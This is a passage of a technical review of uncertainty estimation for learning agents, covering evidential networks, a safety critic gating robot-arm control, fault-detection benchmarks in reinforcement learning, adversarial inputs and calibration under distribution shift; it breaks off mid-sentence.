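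Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, proposed that an evidential network's uncertainty at an input should match the spread of predictions from many ordinary networks, each trained on a fresh data set of the same size. In a simulation with two classes, they trained 100 such ordinary networks and compared the spread with evidential networks' intervals. The intervals differed substantially from the spread, especially where there were no data, and changing λ over a wide range made little difference to the mismatch.

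Their theory explains part of this. Some losses have many equally good solutions, as in the table above, and others are lowest when the network's output expresses no uncertainty about the probabilities. The regulariser prevents both outcomes by fixing what Jürgens and colleagues call an "uncertainty budget" for the training points. The value of λ determines the budget's size.

Their reference is not a perfect standard for alarms, and they do not present it as the ground truth. Like an ensemble's disagreement, it is narrow wherever the networks make the same mistake. The criticism of scale still matters to an engineer, because a threshold chosen for one value of λ cannot be reused for another, and an epistemic variance of 0.5 does not indicate how far the prediction is likely to be from the truth.

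### Replies and revisions

Some researchers accept the criticism but still use the method. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) predict how likely people are to click on search results. They show that their training objective is highest when the model's estimated uncertainty is zero, as the critics would expect. They still consider evidential learning a reasonable heuristic, and discuss the common remedy of rewarding entropy to keep the distributions from collapsing.

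In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe evidential training as a form of Bayesian updating in which λ sets how much each observation counts. They call the resulting score "distributional" uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the class probabilities for one fixed network, and agree that it does not vanish with unlimited data. In their tests, the score closely followed the mutual information, but ensemble disagreement behaved differently. The score's match with mutual information is unsurprising, since both come from the same Dirichlet distribution and are roughly proportional to 1/S when S is large.

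The revised method had mixed results at detecting unfamiliar data. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its evidence score detected house numbers with an average precision of 92.6%, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier evidential method. For photographs of other objects, its average precision was 85.4%, compared with 87.7% for the earlier method. Its results varied by five or six percentage points between runs.

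Pandey and colleagues address a different fault, which affects training. When a network assigns almost no evidence to any class for an example, the gradients of the loss also become very small, so the network learns little from that example. One standard evidential model reached only about 36% accuracy on a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, far below an ordinary classifier. The researchers add a term to the loss that rewards evidence for the correct class. The fault could hinder an agent that retrains on the states it flags as unfamiliar, because those states have the least evidence.

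Shen and colleagues propose returning to several models during training. They train ordinary networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of those networks' predictions. This gives the evidential network a real target, and its epistemic uncertainty does fall with more data. The method was among the best in their detection tests. Training takes about as much computation as training an ensemble, but the agent runs only one network.

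### Evidence from data density

Posterior networks, which Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, calculate the evidence from an estimate of how common an input is. As Shen and colleagues describe them, a network first turns the input x into features z. A second model then estimates the density of each class's training examples around z. The Dirichlet parameters are

αₖ = 1 + Nₖ p(z | k),

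where Nₖ is the number of training examples of class k. If there are 1,000 examples and the density is 0.05, the evidence is 50. Far from the data, where the density might be 0.00001, the evidence is 0.01 and the network falls back on its prior. An ordinary evidential network has no such safeguard, since it may output any amount of evidence for an input unlike its training data.

The safeguard depends on the quality of the features and the density estimate. If pale ice and rock have the same features, as in the earlier landing example, the density is high for both. Density also depends on the scale of the features. Doubling the scale of ten features divides both the density and the evidence by 1,024, even though the inputs are the same. Shen and colleagues found that density models can fail even with a moderate number of features, and that posterior networks had no clear advantage over simpler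 evidential networks on real images.

### A safety critic for robot arms

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, October 2026) provides the strongest evidence for using evidential scores in agents. Its robotics system uses an evidential network to decide when a robot that is still learning should hand control to a recovery policy.

The network is a safety critic, a value function that estimates the risk of a future safety violation instead of future reward. Its training target is 1 if a violation occurs at the current step and the discounted risk estimate for the next state and action otherwise. The critic converts this target to log-odds and outputs the four Normal-Inverse-Gamma parameters for it. It uses these to calculate a predicted risk between 0 and 1 and an epistemic variance.

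Before each action, a gate compares the risk and the variance with their thresholds. If either is too high, the recovery policy acts instead. Shithil and Liu trained that policy on human demonstrations of escaping from near-failures. They chose the thresholds once for each task, from 50 successful and 50 failed runs. For the first task below, the thresholds were 0.44 for risk and 0.56 for variance.

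Because the variance applies to log-odds, the same value can correspond to very different ranges of risk. At a predicted risk of 50%, a variance of 0.56 gives a one-standard-deviation range of 32% to 68%. At 1.8%, the range is only 0.9% to 3.7%, yet the gate would intervene in both cases.

In the two simulated tasks, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the stack, or carry a square nut to a peg. In the third task, a real arm had to plug a USB connector into a motherboard without pressing too hard or touching forbidden areas. The shifted conditions for this task included unfamiliar objects on the table and different cable layouts.

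On the USB task, Shithil and Liu compared the critic against dropout and an ensemble. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and the Brier score is the average squared difference between probabilities and outcomes. Lower values are better for both.

| Measure | Dropout | Ensemble | SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, familiar conditions | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
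| AUROC, shifted conditions | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Calibration error, familiar | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Calibration error, shifted | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Brier score, familiar | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Brier score, shifted | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

SEVI is modestly better than the ensemble at ranking and much better calibrated. However, calibration error concerns probabilities, so these figures do not establish that the epistemic variance has the right scale. In the shifted USB conditions, the critic recognised 91% of safe runs but only 57% of unsafe ones, compared with 85% and 43% for the ensemble.

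In another test, Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 20, 100 or 200 runs from one region where the USB task often failed. Its epistemic variance on held-out runs fell as the data increased. This is compatible with the theoretical criticism of evidential networks, which concerns the score's absolute size and its behavior with unlimited data. A score can fall over a limited range of dataset sizes without settling at the correct value.

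The main test counted unsafe events while the robots learned. The comparison system had the same recovery policy but an ordinary safety critic, which predicts only risk.

| Task | Ordinary critic | SEVI, risk threshold only | SEVI, both thresholds | Fall from ordinary critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 220 | 234 | 154 | 30.0% |
| Nut | 358 | 360 | 310 | 13.4% |
| USB | 35 | 32 | 15 | 57.1% |

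With the risk threshold alone, SEVI was no better overall than the ordinary critic, so the improvement came from adding the uncertainty threshold. Success rates also rose, from 68% to 83% on the USB task, which suggests the gate was not simply stopping the robot from working. But uncertainty was a poor trigger on its own. Across the three tasks, using both thresholds led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than using risk alone and 31.1% fewer than using uncertainty alone.

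These results support using epistemic uncertainty alongside risk more firmly than they support evidential networks, because none of the systems in the main test used an ensemble's disagreement as the second trigger. An ensemble would have been fast enough to try. On the real robot, it took about 8 milliseconds per decision and SEVI took 2.6, but the arm acted only once every 100 milliseconds. A second threshold also adds another condition that can trigger an intervention, so comparing systems at equal intervention rates would be more informative. Shithil and Liu offer no guarantee against violations, and they note that control can switch back and forth near failure early in training.

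### Poor detection in photographs

A month later, in *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable result in a much broader comparison of 23 methods on photographs. They used the epistemic score that each method's inventors recommend. The table gives AUROCs for some of the methods, with unfamiliar images that were either similar to the training classes or clearly different.

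| Method | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, different | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Evidential classifier | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| Natural posterior network | – | – | 0.256 | 0.220 |

The evidential classifier did worse than a single ordinary network in every column. The posterior network was only slightly worse than the single network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but close to chance on ImageNet, which has 1,000. The natural posterior network, a later variant, usually ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones. It was also unusually bad at rejecting its own errors, so its training may have gone wrong. Shen and colleagues had found this variant comparable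 to other evidential methods on CIFAR-10, which suggests that results depend heavily on the implementation.

Both sets of results can be correct because they concern different models and tasks. Hofman and colleagues tested whether Dirichlet classifiers could detect that an image came from a new source. SEVI uses the Normal-Inverse-Gamma form to assess a single quantity, the risk of failure. Its critic learned from examples of failure on the same task, and its thresholds came from runs of that task, so the gate needed only a useful ranking within a narrow range of situations. The photographs in the classifier tests were far more varied, and the classifiers had no examples of what they were supposed to reject.

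The theory predicts this kind of unevenness. If the score partly reflects how quickly a network learned, or how its evidence extrapolates, it will work only where those things coincide with unfamiliarity. SEVI's advantage over an ensemble on one USB task is therefore weak reason to expect the same advantage on another robot, even with the same network and the same λ.

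## Tests of the scores on faults, shifts and adversarial inputs

Researchers who compared uncertainty scores on simulated agents have reached opposite rankings, partly because they chose very different unfamiliar states. Two benchmarks from 2026 test every score on the same faults. In both, ensemble disagreement does worse than checking whether the model's last prediction came true.

### Two early comparisons

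In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed the physics of two balancing tasks and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. In CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, they multiplied or divided gravity, the masses, the pole's length and the motor's force by up to ten. They scored states by how much the agent's outputs varied, using dropout, DropConnect (a variant that switches off connections instead of units) and ensembles. They concluded that ensembles worked best overall.

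Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's detailed results favour ensembles less clearly than their headline figures, which are each method's best result from five trials. With a pole four times the normal length, the best AUROC was 0.993 for ensembles and 0.987 for DropConnect, but the averages were 0.883 and 0.880. In Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a pole up and hold it there, dropout's best result was 0.727 and the ensembles' best was 0.619. The researchers tested only altered versions in which the trained agent failed, and no altered version of CartPole has results for both dropout and ensembles.

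Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They added uncertainty estimates to agents' value functions on CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot, where a two-part arm must swing its end up to a given height. Scores from deep kernel learning and posterior networks separated familiar from unfamiliar states very well, while dropout and ensembles did poorly. On CartPole, increasing the ensemble from 10 networks to 80 made little difference.

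To create unfamiliar states, the test replaced the state at every step with random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1, whatever the agent had just done. Such states are easy to tell from real ones. A CartPole run ends once the pole leans more than 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians, and a randomly drawn angle exceeds that limit 79% of the time. On LunarLander, the two numbers that show whether the legs touch the ground are always 0 or 1 in a real flight, so checking them would expose every noisy state.

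When gravity is doubled, an agent still moves through a sequence of states, many of them within the range it met in training. Charpentier and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the uncertainty of deep kernels and posterior networks approaches its prior level, which is high, as the values describing a state grow without limit. This result helps with extreme states but not with ordinary-looking ones. In milder tests, they altered the observations, actions or physics by varying amounts. Deep kernels and posterior networks still gave higher uncertainty for most kinds of change, but altered actions, which the proofs do not cover, were the most challenging.

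The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested neither deep kernels nor posterior networks, so ensembles were only the best of three methods. The posterior networks also had an easier task here, with control states of only four to eight numbers, than in the photograph tests by Hofman and colleagues, where they performed close to chance with 1,000 classes. Neither team ran the other's test, and the study designs do not explain why ensembles did badly on pure noise, which should be an easy case.

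### Matched-time comparison

A score can also look good merely because it changes during a run. Suppose a detector ignores the lander and outputs the number of steps since the flight began. If a fault starts at step 166, every faulty step scores higher than every earlier, normal step, and the AUROC is 1.

OOD-RL-Bench (Mittag et al., July 2026) deals with this problem by comparing each score from a faulty flight with the score at the same step of a fault-free flight with the same random seed. In this matched-time comparison, the step counter has an AUROC of 0.5 because it outputs 300 at step 300 of both flights.

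One detector in the benchmark, which estimates how quickly a flight diverges from similar recorded flights, was not much better than the step counter. Its AUROC was 0.90 when Mittag and colleagues compared faulty steps with earlier normal ones, but 0.54 in the matched-time comparison. Its score also rises late in ordinary flights. When the researchers labelled the later part of fault-free flights as faulty, the detector still had an AUROC of 0.81.

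The benchmark tests eight detectors on nine faults, with 20 faulty flights for each fault. Five faults alter a recording of the lander's sensors by adding noise, setting readings to zero, shuffling them in time, shifting them all or delaying them. The other four act during the flight, either by making an engine command stick or by stretching the craft's movements abruptly, gradually or only when the main engine fires. The table gives averages over all nine faults for six of the detectors.

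| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Steps until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, probabilistic ensemble | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Summary of recent observations | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Density of the training states | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
| Distance from the average state | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| Divergence from similar flights | 0.539 | 74.2% | 261.6 |

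The prediction-error detector samples possible next states from several networks and measures the distance from the real next state to the nearest sample. It ranked faulty steps much better than disagreement did, but took about twice as long to raise an alarm. As in the earlier lander example, the delay comes from setting the alarm threshold at the highest score on held-out normal flights. Most of the other detectors set theirs at a high percentile, so the delays in the table do not show which score responds sooner.

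No detector was best for every fault. The density of the training states worked best for a stuck engine, with an AUROC of 0.919. Repeating the wrong command soon takes the lander into states that are rare in training, and the density score detects those states rather than the stuck engine itself.

The prediction-error detector's AUROC also depended heavily on the size of the fault. It was 0.608 when a fault stretched every movement by 15%, 0.826 at 60% and 0.927 at 120%. An average over faults therefore depends on how severe the researchers made them. These results come from a single trained policy on one task.

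### Fifteen detectors in six environments

A larger follow-up study by Mittag and colleagues addresses both limitations. It covers LunarLander, Acrobot, three simulated walking or running robots, and a small version of the video game Breakout, with ten separately trained policies for each. Before running any detector, the researchers set five severity levels for each fault based on its measured effect on the recorded data.

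The main results cover only the four faults that could be graded this way in all six environments: sensor noise, readings set to zero, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator. The table shows four of the fifteen detectors. All four used a threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, so their delays can be compared.

| Score | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Steps until alarm |
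|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Prediction error, one model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| Prediction error, probabilistic ensemble | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |

The prediction error of a single ordinary network outperformed ensemble disagreement in all six environments. The network had a fifth as many parameters as the ensemble, and its error triggered an alarm in less than half the time. Measuring prediction error with a probabilistic ensemble instead improved the average AUROC only slightly.

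The best detector, ACTI ("action-conditioned transition irreversibility"), uses two models. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the previous state from the next state and action. ACTI takes the difference between the log-likelihoods that the two models assign to the observed transition. It then calculates how many standard deviations that difference is from its normal average at the current time step. For example, if the average at step 300 is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, a difference of 10 becomes 3. The final score is the average of these values over the last 20 steps.

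Running the model backwards did not help, though the researchers had hoped it would cancel out the effect of steps that are simply hard to predict. A version with only the forward model had about the same AUROC and raised its alarm two steps sooner, and the researchers recommend it over their own method. The improvement came mostly from averaging over recent steps, which raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 for faults of moderate severity but lengthened the delay before an alarm from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Correcting for the time step and including the action in the models each added about 0.01 to the AUROC.

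ACTI is therefore best understood as a processed prediction error. The disagreement score in the same study had no averaging or time correction, and might have improved with them. It is fairer to compare disagreement (0.864) with the prediction error of a single model (0.911), because both scores are unprocessed.

### Disagreement and prediction error

As explained earlier, disagreement depends only on the state sₜ and the action aₜ. Prediction error also needs the state that follows:

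eₜ = ‖sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ)‖,

where f(sₜ, aₜ) is the predicted next state. At the first burst of the lander's changed engine, the craft gains 2.0 m/s of upward speed instead of the predicted 1.0 m/s. If errors are normally about 0.05 m/s, this one is twenty times the usual size, but disagreement is no higher than with the original engine.

This difference also explains why disagreement did fairly well on the four main faults. Three of them corrupt the recorded state, so the networks receive inputs unlike their training data and their predictions can diverge. Disagreement does much worse when the inputs look normal and only their sequence or consequences are wrong. The next table gives the same study's AUROCs for some of the faults that the researchers could grade only in certain environments.

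| Environment and fault | Disagreement | Prediction error, one model | Prediction error, probabilistic ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, readings shuffled in time | 0.668 | 0.898 | 0.932 |
| LunarLander, movements stretched | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.790 |
| LunarLander, stretching that grows gradually | 0.526 | 0.633 | 0.729 |
| LunarLander, delayed observations | 0.518 | 0.688 | 0.733 |
| Acrobot, movements stretched | 0.587 | 0.868 | 0.948 |
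| Acrobot, one action weakened | 0.512 | 0.565 | 0.622 |
| Breakout, movements stretched | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.727 |

On LunarLander and Acrobot, disagreement was close to chance at detecting every fault that changed how the craft or arm moved. Breakout is an exception. Its frames consist of zeros and ones, so stretching the change between two frames may produce images the game never shows, making the input itself unfamiliar.

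Prediction error can be measured only after the action, once the next state is observed. This wait took one step in these tests, but the alarm based on one model's prediction error still sounded about 15 steps sooner than the alarm based on disagreement. Even a one-step delay can be too long if the action is irreversible, such as cutting the engine just above the ground.

A planner also has to compare actions it has not taken, for which no next state exists, and disagreement can help with this. If the members of an ensemble predict that a burst at a steep tilt will gain anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8 m/s, the agent has a reason to avoid the burst before it fires the engine. The benchmarks do not measure this benefit, because they begin a fault at a fixed step and score how well a detector separates the steps that follow from normal ones. Their results are strong evidence against relying on disagreement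 to detect faults, but they do not test its use in choosing actions. An engineer who already has an ensemble of dynamics models can compute both scores from the same predictions.

### Faults that remain hard

Delayed observations are hard to detect because every reading is genuine. If the lander's sensors lag by five steps, the detector receives two consecutive states that the craft really passed through, and the only error is that they are paired with the action from five steps later. This error disappears while the craft coasts with its engines off, because the command is the same as it was five steps earlier.

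The results fit this explanation. On LunarLander, ACTI detected delays with an AUROC of about 0.68, but a version without actions reached only 0.517. In Breakout, one model's prediction error was at chance, and the best detector, which accumulates evidence from windows of recent observations, reached 0.720.

These tests may also make delays look harder to detect than they would be in use. Mittag and colleagues inserted the delay into the recording after the flight, so the policy had flown with up-to-date readings. A policy that acted on late readings would probably overcorrect, and the craft's swings might make the fault easier to detect, but by then the delay would already be affecting the flight.

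A fault that depends on the action, such as the changed main engine, is similarly hard to detect. In OOD-RL-Bench, the detector with the best AUROC on the engine fault scored 0.636 and never raised an alarm before the flight ended.

Part of the difficulty is that the benchmark counts every step after the fault begins as faulty, including steps on which the main engine is off and the craft behaves normally. Suppose the engine fires on 20% of the steps labelled faulty, and a perfect detector scores those steps above all normal ones but cannot distinguish the rest from normal steps. Its AUROC would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A detector can therefore respond correctly to every engine firing and still have a low AUROC.

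Averaging over recent steps should help with such intermittent faults, because a high score then persists after the engine stops. In Breakout, where the fault weakens the effect of one action, ACTI reached 0.894, compared with 0.610 for a single model's prediction error. It did not help much on Acrobot, where no detector exceeded 0.645.

The evidence on these difficult faults is thin. In the larger study, the researchers excluded 15 of the 54 fault-environment combinations because they could not grade the fault's severity properly. This happened in four of the six environments for delays, and in four for action-dependent faults. The main averages therefore leave out the two faults that OOD-RL-Bench had found hardest. All the results also come from simulators, with faults that begin at a preset step.

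### Small deliberate changes to the input

Adversarial inputs, unlike sensor faults and engine changes, are deliberate. Somebody alters an input slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network gives a wrong answer. The measurements below come from classifiers, but an agent that acts on camera images relies on similar networks.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested four classifiers that predict Dirichlet distributions, including an evidential network and a posterior network. They used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well low uncertainty identified correct answers. The posterior network scored 98.7% on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. Small alterations reduced this to 56.2%, and alterations two and a half times as large reduced it to 7.8%. The evidential network's score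 fell from 97.9% to 57.2% and then to 10.2%.

These falls exaggerate the damage to the ranking. An uninformative score would have an area equal to the share of correct answers, so the area tends to drop when alterations make more answers wrong, even if the uncertainty score ranks answers as well as before.

In a second, more direct test, Kopetzki and colleagues checked whether the uncertainty scores could separate altered images from the originals. None of the four classifiers could do this reliably, even when the alterations were larger. For example, one altered photograph of a frog was classified as a "deer" or a "bird" with about as much evidence as the original, or more. These alterations were designed only to change the label. They also showed that alterations designed to change the uncertainty score can make familiar images look unfamiliar, and vice versa.

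Uncertainty sometimes rises, as it should, when an altered input causes a wrong label. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) measured dropout uncertainty for a classifier of landmines and other unexploded weapons. For one image that the classifier labelled correctly, the uncertainty was 0.222. After alterations that caused a wrong label, it was 0.278 for the smallest change, 0.434 when the change was 10 times larger and 0.555 when it was 50 times larger. An alarm threshold of 0.4 would have caught the two larger changes but missed the smallest. These figures come from only one image, and the classifier was also fairly uncertain about some unaltered images that it labelled correctly.

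Adversarial training, which includes altered images in a classifier's training data, can make the classifier harder to fool but does not necessarily make its uncertainty more useful. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt compared many versions of the method under the same conditions in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (July 2026). They judged each classifier on its accuracy and on how well it could avoid errors by declining to answer when its entropy was high. Several versions improved accuracy on altered images but made uncertainty worse at ranking wrong answers above correct ones.

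For example, suppose two classifiers each see 100 altered images and answer only the 50 about which they are least uncertain. The first would be right on 50 of the 100 if it answered them all, but its uncertainty scores rank the images well, so 45 of its 50 answers are correct. The second would be right on 60 of the 100, but its scores rank them badly, so only 40 of its 50 answers are correct, and it makes twice as many errors as the first despite being more accurate overall.

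Sournac and colleagues propose a form of evidential training that penalises changes in the network's Dirichlet parameters when the image is altered. They prove that if the logarithm of every parameter changes by at most ρ, the total evidence (including the prior) changes by a factor of at most e^ρ and each predicted probability by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, the total can rise by at most 11% and a probability by at most 22%. On CIFAR-10, the method gave a better combination of accuracy and ranking than earlier adversarial training.

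The proof does not guarantee that ρ will be small for a new image, since training only encourages this. Evidential networks can also be hard to train this way. Pandey and colleagues found that the result depended on how strongly training penalised evidence for wrong classes, and that adversarial training could become ineffective.

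## Calibration of uncertainty used for decisions

Most of the tests so far measured how well a score ranks cases, but deciding whether a risk is worth taking also requires accurate probabilities. Engineers can check and correct these probabilities against recorded outcomes. But such a check averages over the recorded states, and the agent's choices can lead it to different ones.

### Definitions and a worked example

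Suppose a model gives probability H(X) that a landing with input X will fail, and Y is 1 if it does fail. The model is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | H(X) = p) = p for every p.

Of all landings with a stated failure probability of 20%, a fifth should fail.

For a continuous outcome, the model gives a whole distribution. Let F_X⁻¹(p) be the value that the outcome should stay at or below with probability p. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, call such a model calibrated if

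P(Y ≤ F_X⁻¹(p)) = p for every p.

Under the second definition of calibration, 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. If a model predicts that a burst of the lander's engine will add 1.0 m/s, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.1, its 90% interval runs from 0.84 to 1.16 m/s. This definition is weaker than the first because it averages over all predictions, so intervals that are too wide in some states can make up for intervals that are too narrow in others.

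To find the expected calibration error, an engineer sorts N predictions into bins and computes

ECE = Σₛ (nₛ/N) |observed frequencyₛ − average stated probabilityₛ|,

where nₛ is the number of predictions in bin s. The following invented figures are for 1,000 landings.

| Stated probability of a safe landing | Landings | Safe landings | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 5 points |
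| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0 |

The error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.055.

A model that gave 78% for every landing would have a calibration error of zero, because 780 of the 1,000 landings were safe, but it could not distinguish a good approach from a bad one. Forecasts need to be sharp as well as calibrated, with probabilities close to 0 or 1, or narrow intervals. The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards both qualities. It is 0.160 for the model in the table and 0.172 for the constant forecast, so the model in the table scores better despite its worse calibration error. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out that an uninformative forecast can have zero expected calibration error, and that the error also depends on how the engineer chooses the bins.

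### Recalibration with held-out data

Kuleshov and colleagues proposed a correction for any model that predicts a distribution. For each held-out example, the engineer computes the probability that the model gave to values at or below the actual outcome. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the model is calibrated. If they aren't, the engineer calculates the share of them at or below each level from 0 to 1, and fits a smooth or stepped nondecreasing curve to those shares.

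For example, if only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the model's 95% limits, then R(0.95) = 0.80 and those limits are really 80% limits. To get a true 95% limit, the engineer finds the p at which R(p) = 0.95. If that p is 0.997, for instance, the engineer uses the model's 99.7% limit.

With enough data from the same source, this procedure always produces calibrated intervals. It reduced the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight standard data sets tested, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For Bayesian linear regression, it slightly increased the error on two of the eight. Kuleshov and colleagues advised fitting R on separate data, but their own experiments reused the training data. They saw no significant overfitting, though a network that fits its training data too closely would cause R to produce intervals that are too narrow.

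Recalibration cannot add information about individual states, because it applies the same curve R to all of them. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) demonstrated this by taking a network that locates objects in images and replacing its uncertainties with random numbers unrelated to the real errors. Recalibration still made these numbers almost perfectly calibrated, even though an alarm based on them would go off at random.

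### Calibrated dynamics models

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added this correction to agents that plan with a dynamics model. After each round of experience, the agent splits its recorded transitions into a training set and a calibration set. It trains the dynamics model on the training set, fits R on the calibration set, and plans with the corrected model.

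Malik and colleagues proved that a calibrated model gives the correct value for a policy, averaged over the states that the policy visits. This guarantee also holds for a model that ignores the state and action and always predicts the policy's usual mix of next states, even though such a model could not help an agent choose between two actions.

The experiments were more encouraging. In the first, an agent repeatedly chose among options with unknown rewards, using upper confidence limits to decide which to try. As expected, recalibration made no difference on artificial data that fitted the agent's linear model. On four real data sets, where the model was wrong, recalibration raised the total reward every time. In the best case, the reward rose from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200.

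In the second experiment, an agent ordered 100 perishable products for a supermarket, using recorded sales. With the original model, it ordered too little. Recalibration raised waste from 1.0% to 2.2% of the units shipped but cut shortages from 5.4% to 2.8%. The total of wasted and missing units fell 18%, from 20,506 to 16,793, although the paper's text gives a 14% drop.

Malik and colleagues recalibrated a version of the ensemble planner PETS. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, the recalibrated agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 time steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed.

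All three tests measured reward in the environment where the agent was learning, and none introduced a fault or an unfamiliar state. Malik and colleagues also note that an uncalibrated model can work well if it ranks the agent's actions correctly. Their results support using recalibration to improve planning under familiar conditions, where the calibration set stays current with the agent's experience.

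### When the inputs change

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether calibration holds when the inputs change. One of their methods was temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's internal class scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. If two classes have scores that differ by 4, the leading class gets a probability of 98% with T = 1 and 88% with T = 2. The engineer chooses T on held-out data and applies it to every input.

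One study trained classifiers on two collections of photographs and distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. Temperature scaling kept calibration error low on the original images and under mild distortion, but the error rose considerably as the distortion grew. Ensembles were better calibrated under strong distortion, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Larger single networks did not match the ensembles, so size alone did not explain the advantage.

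Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, later studied naturally occurring shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a different region's wildlife. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Ensembles again improved calibration, and the best results came from ensembles of classifiers adapted from large pretrained models, especially when each member was recalibrated before averaging.

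For a single classifier, adding a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration data was the most effective step. In ensembles, the same step worsened the trade-off between calibration on familiar and shifted images. Methods that improved calibration on shifted data often worsened it on familiar data, so an engineer has to decide which conditions matter more.

### When only the policy changes

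An agent can lose calibration when its policy changes, even if its environment and model stay the same. Suppose 90% of the lander's recorded actions were gentle bursts and the other 10% were hard bursts. The model's 90% prediction intervals contained the outcome 96% of the time for gentle bursts, but only 36% of the time for hard ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 36% = 90%, so the model looks calibrated. Under a new policy that uses hard bursts half the time, coverage would fall to 66%.

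Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how calibration degrades when a robot's actions differ from those in the calibration data. They used a fixed world model that predicts features of a robot arm's next camera image, and 192 recorded transitions from 15 episodes of picking, pushing and folding. With conformal prediction, which sets error limits from held-out errors, they built prediction sets meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. They then resampled the recordings so that the calibration data favoured small movements and the test data favoured large ones. As they strengthened this contrast, the share of outcomes inside the sets fell from 90.2% to 81.6%, 69.0% and finally 55.0%.

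The remedy is to give each calibration example a weight that reflects how common it will be under the new policy:

w(s, a) = (new frequency of state s / old frequency) × (new probability of action a in s / old probability).

If the lander's states are equally common under both policies, hard bursts get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and gentle ones 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. In the robot data, weights estimated by a classifier restored coverage to 90.9% under the strongest contrast. The weighting reduced precision, because the 500 weighted examples carried only about as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at five made better use of the data but reduced coverage to 83.8%.

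These results come from resampled recordings, so no new policy controlled the arm. The weights also require that each state and action lead to the same outcomes as before, and that the old data include everything the new policy will do. The first condition fails when the lander's engine changes, and the second fails in states missing from the recordings, where a warning matters most.

### Averages that hide dangerous states

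A model can be calibrated over all states and badly wrong in a few. Suppose it predicts a 3% chance of failure for each of 1,000 landings, and 15 of the 980 ordinary landings and 15 of the 20 steep ones fail. With 30 failures in total, the calibration error is zero, although the true risk on a steep landing is about 75%. An agent that hands over control when the predicted risk exceeds 20% would never do so.

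A model's internal description of a state can leave out what makes the state dangerous. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to choose a safe action. A model that treats the two histories alike can still be right on average, and a planner that exploits the model's errors makes the problem worse.

Checking steep approaches separately would expose the problem in this example, but rare states provide little evidence. If 20 steep landings had all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The engineer must also know in advance which group of states to check.

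### Errors that add up over a rollout

Calibration at one step says little about calibration a hundred steps later. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a simple bound on how prediction errors grow. Let ε be the largest one-step error, and suppose the true dynamics multiply the distance between two states by at most L per step. The error at the next step is then at most ε plus L times the current error, so after k steps it is at most

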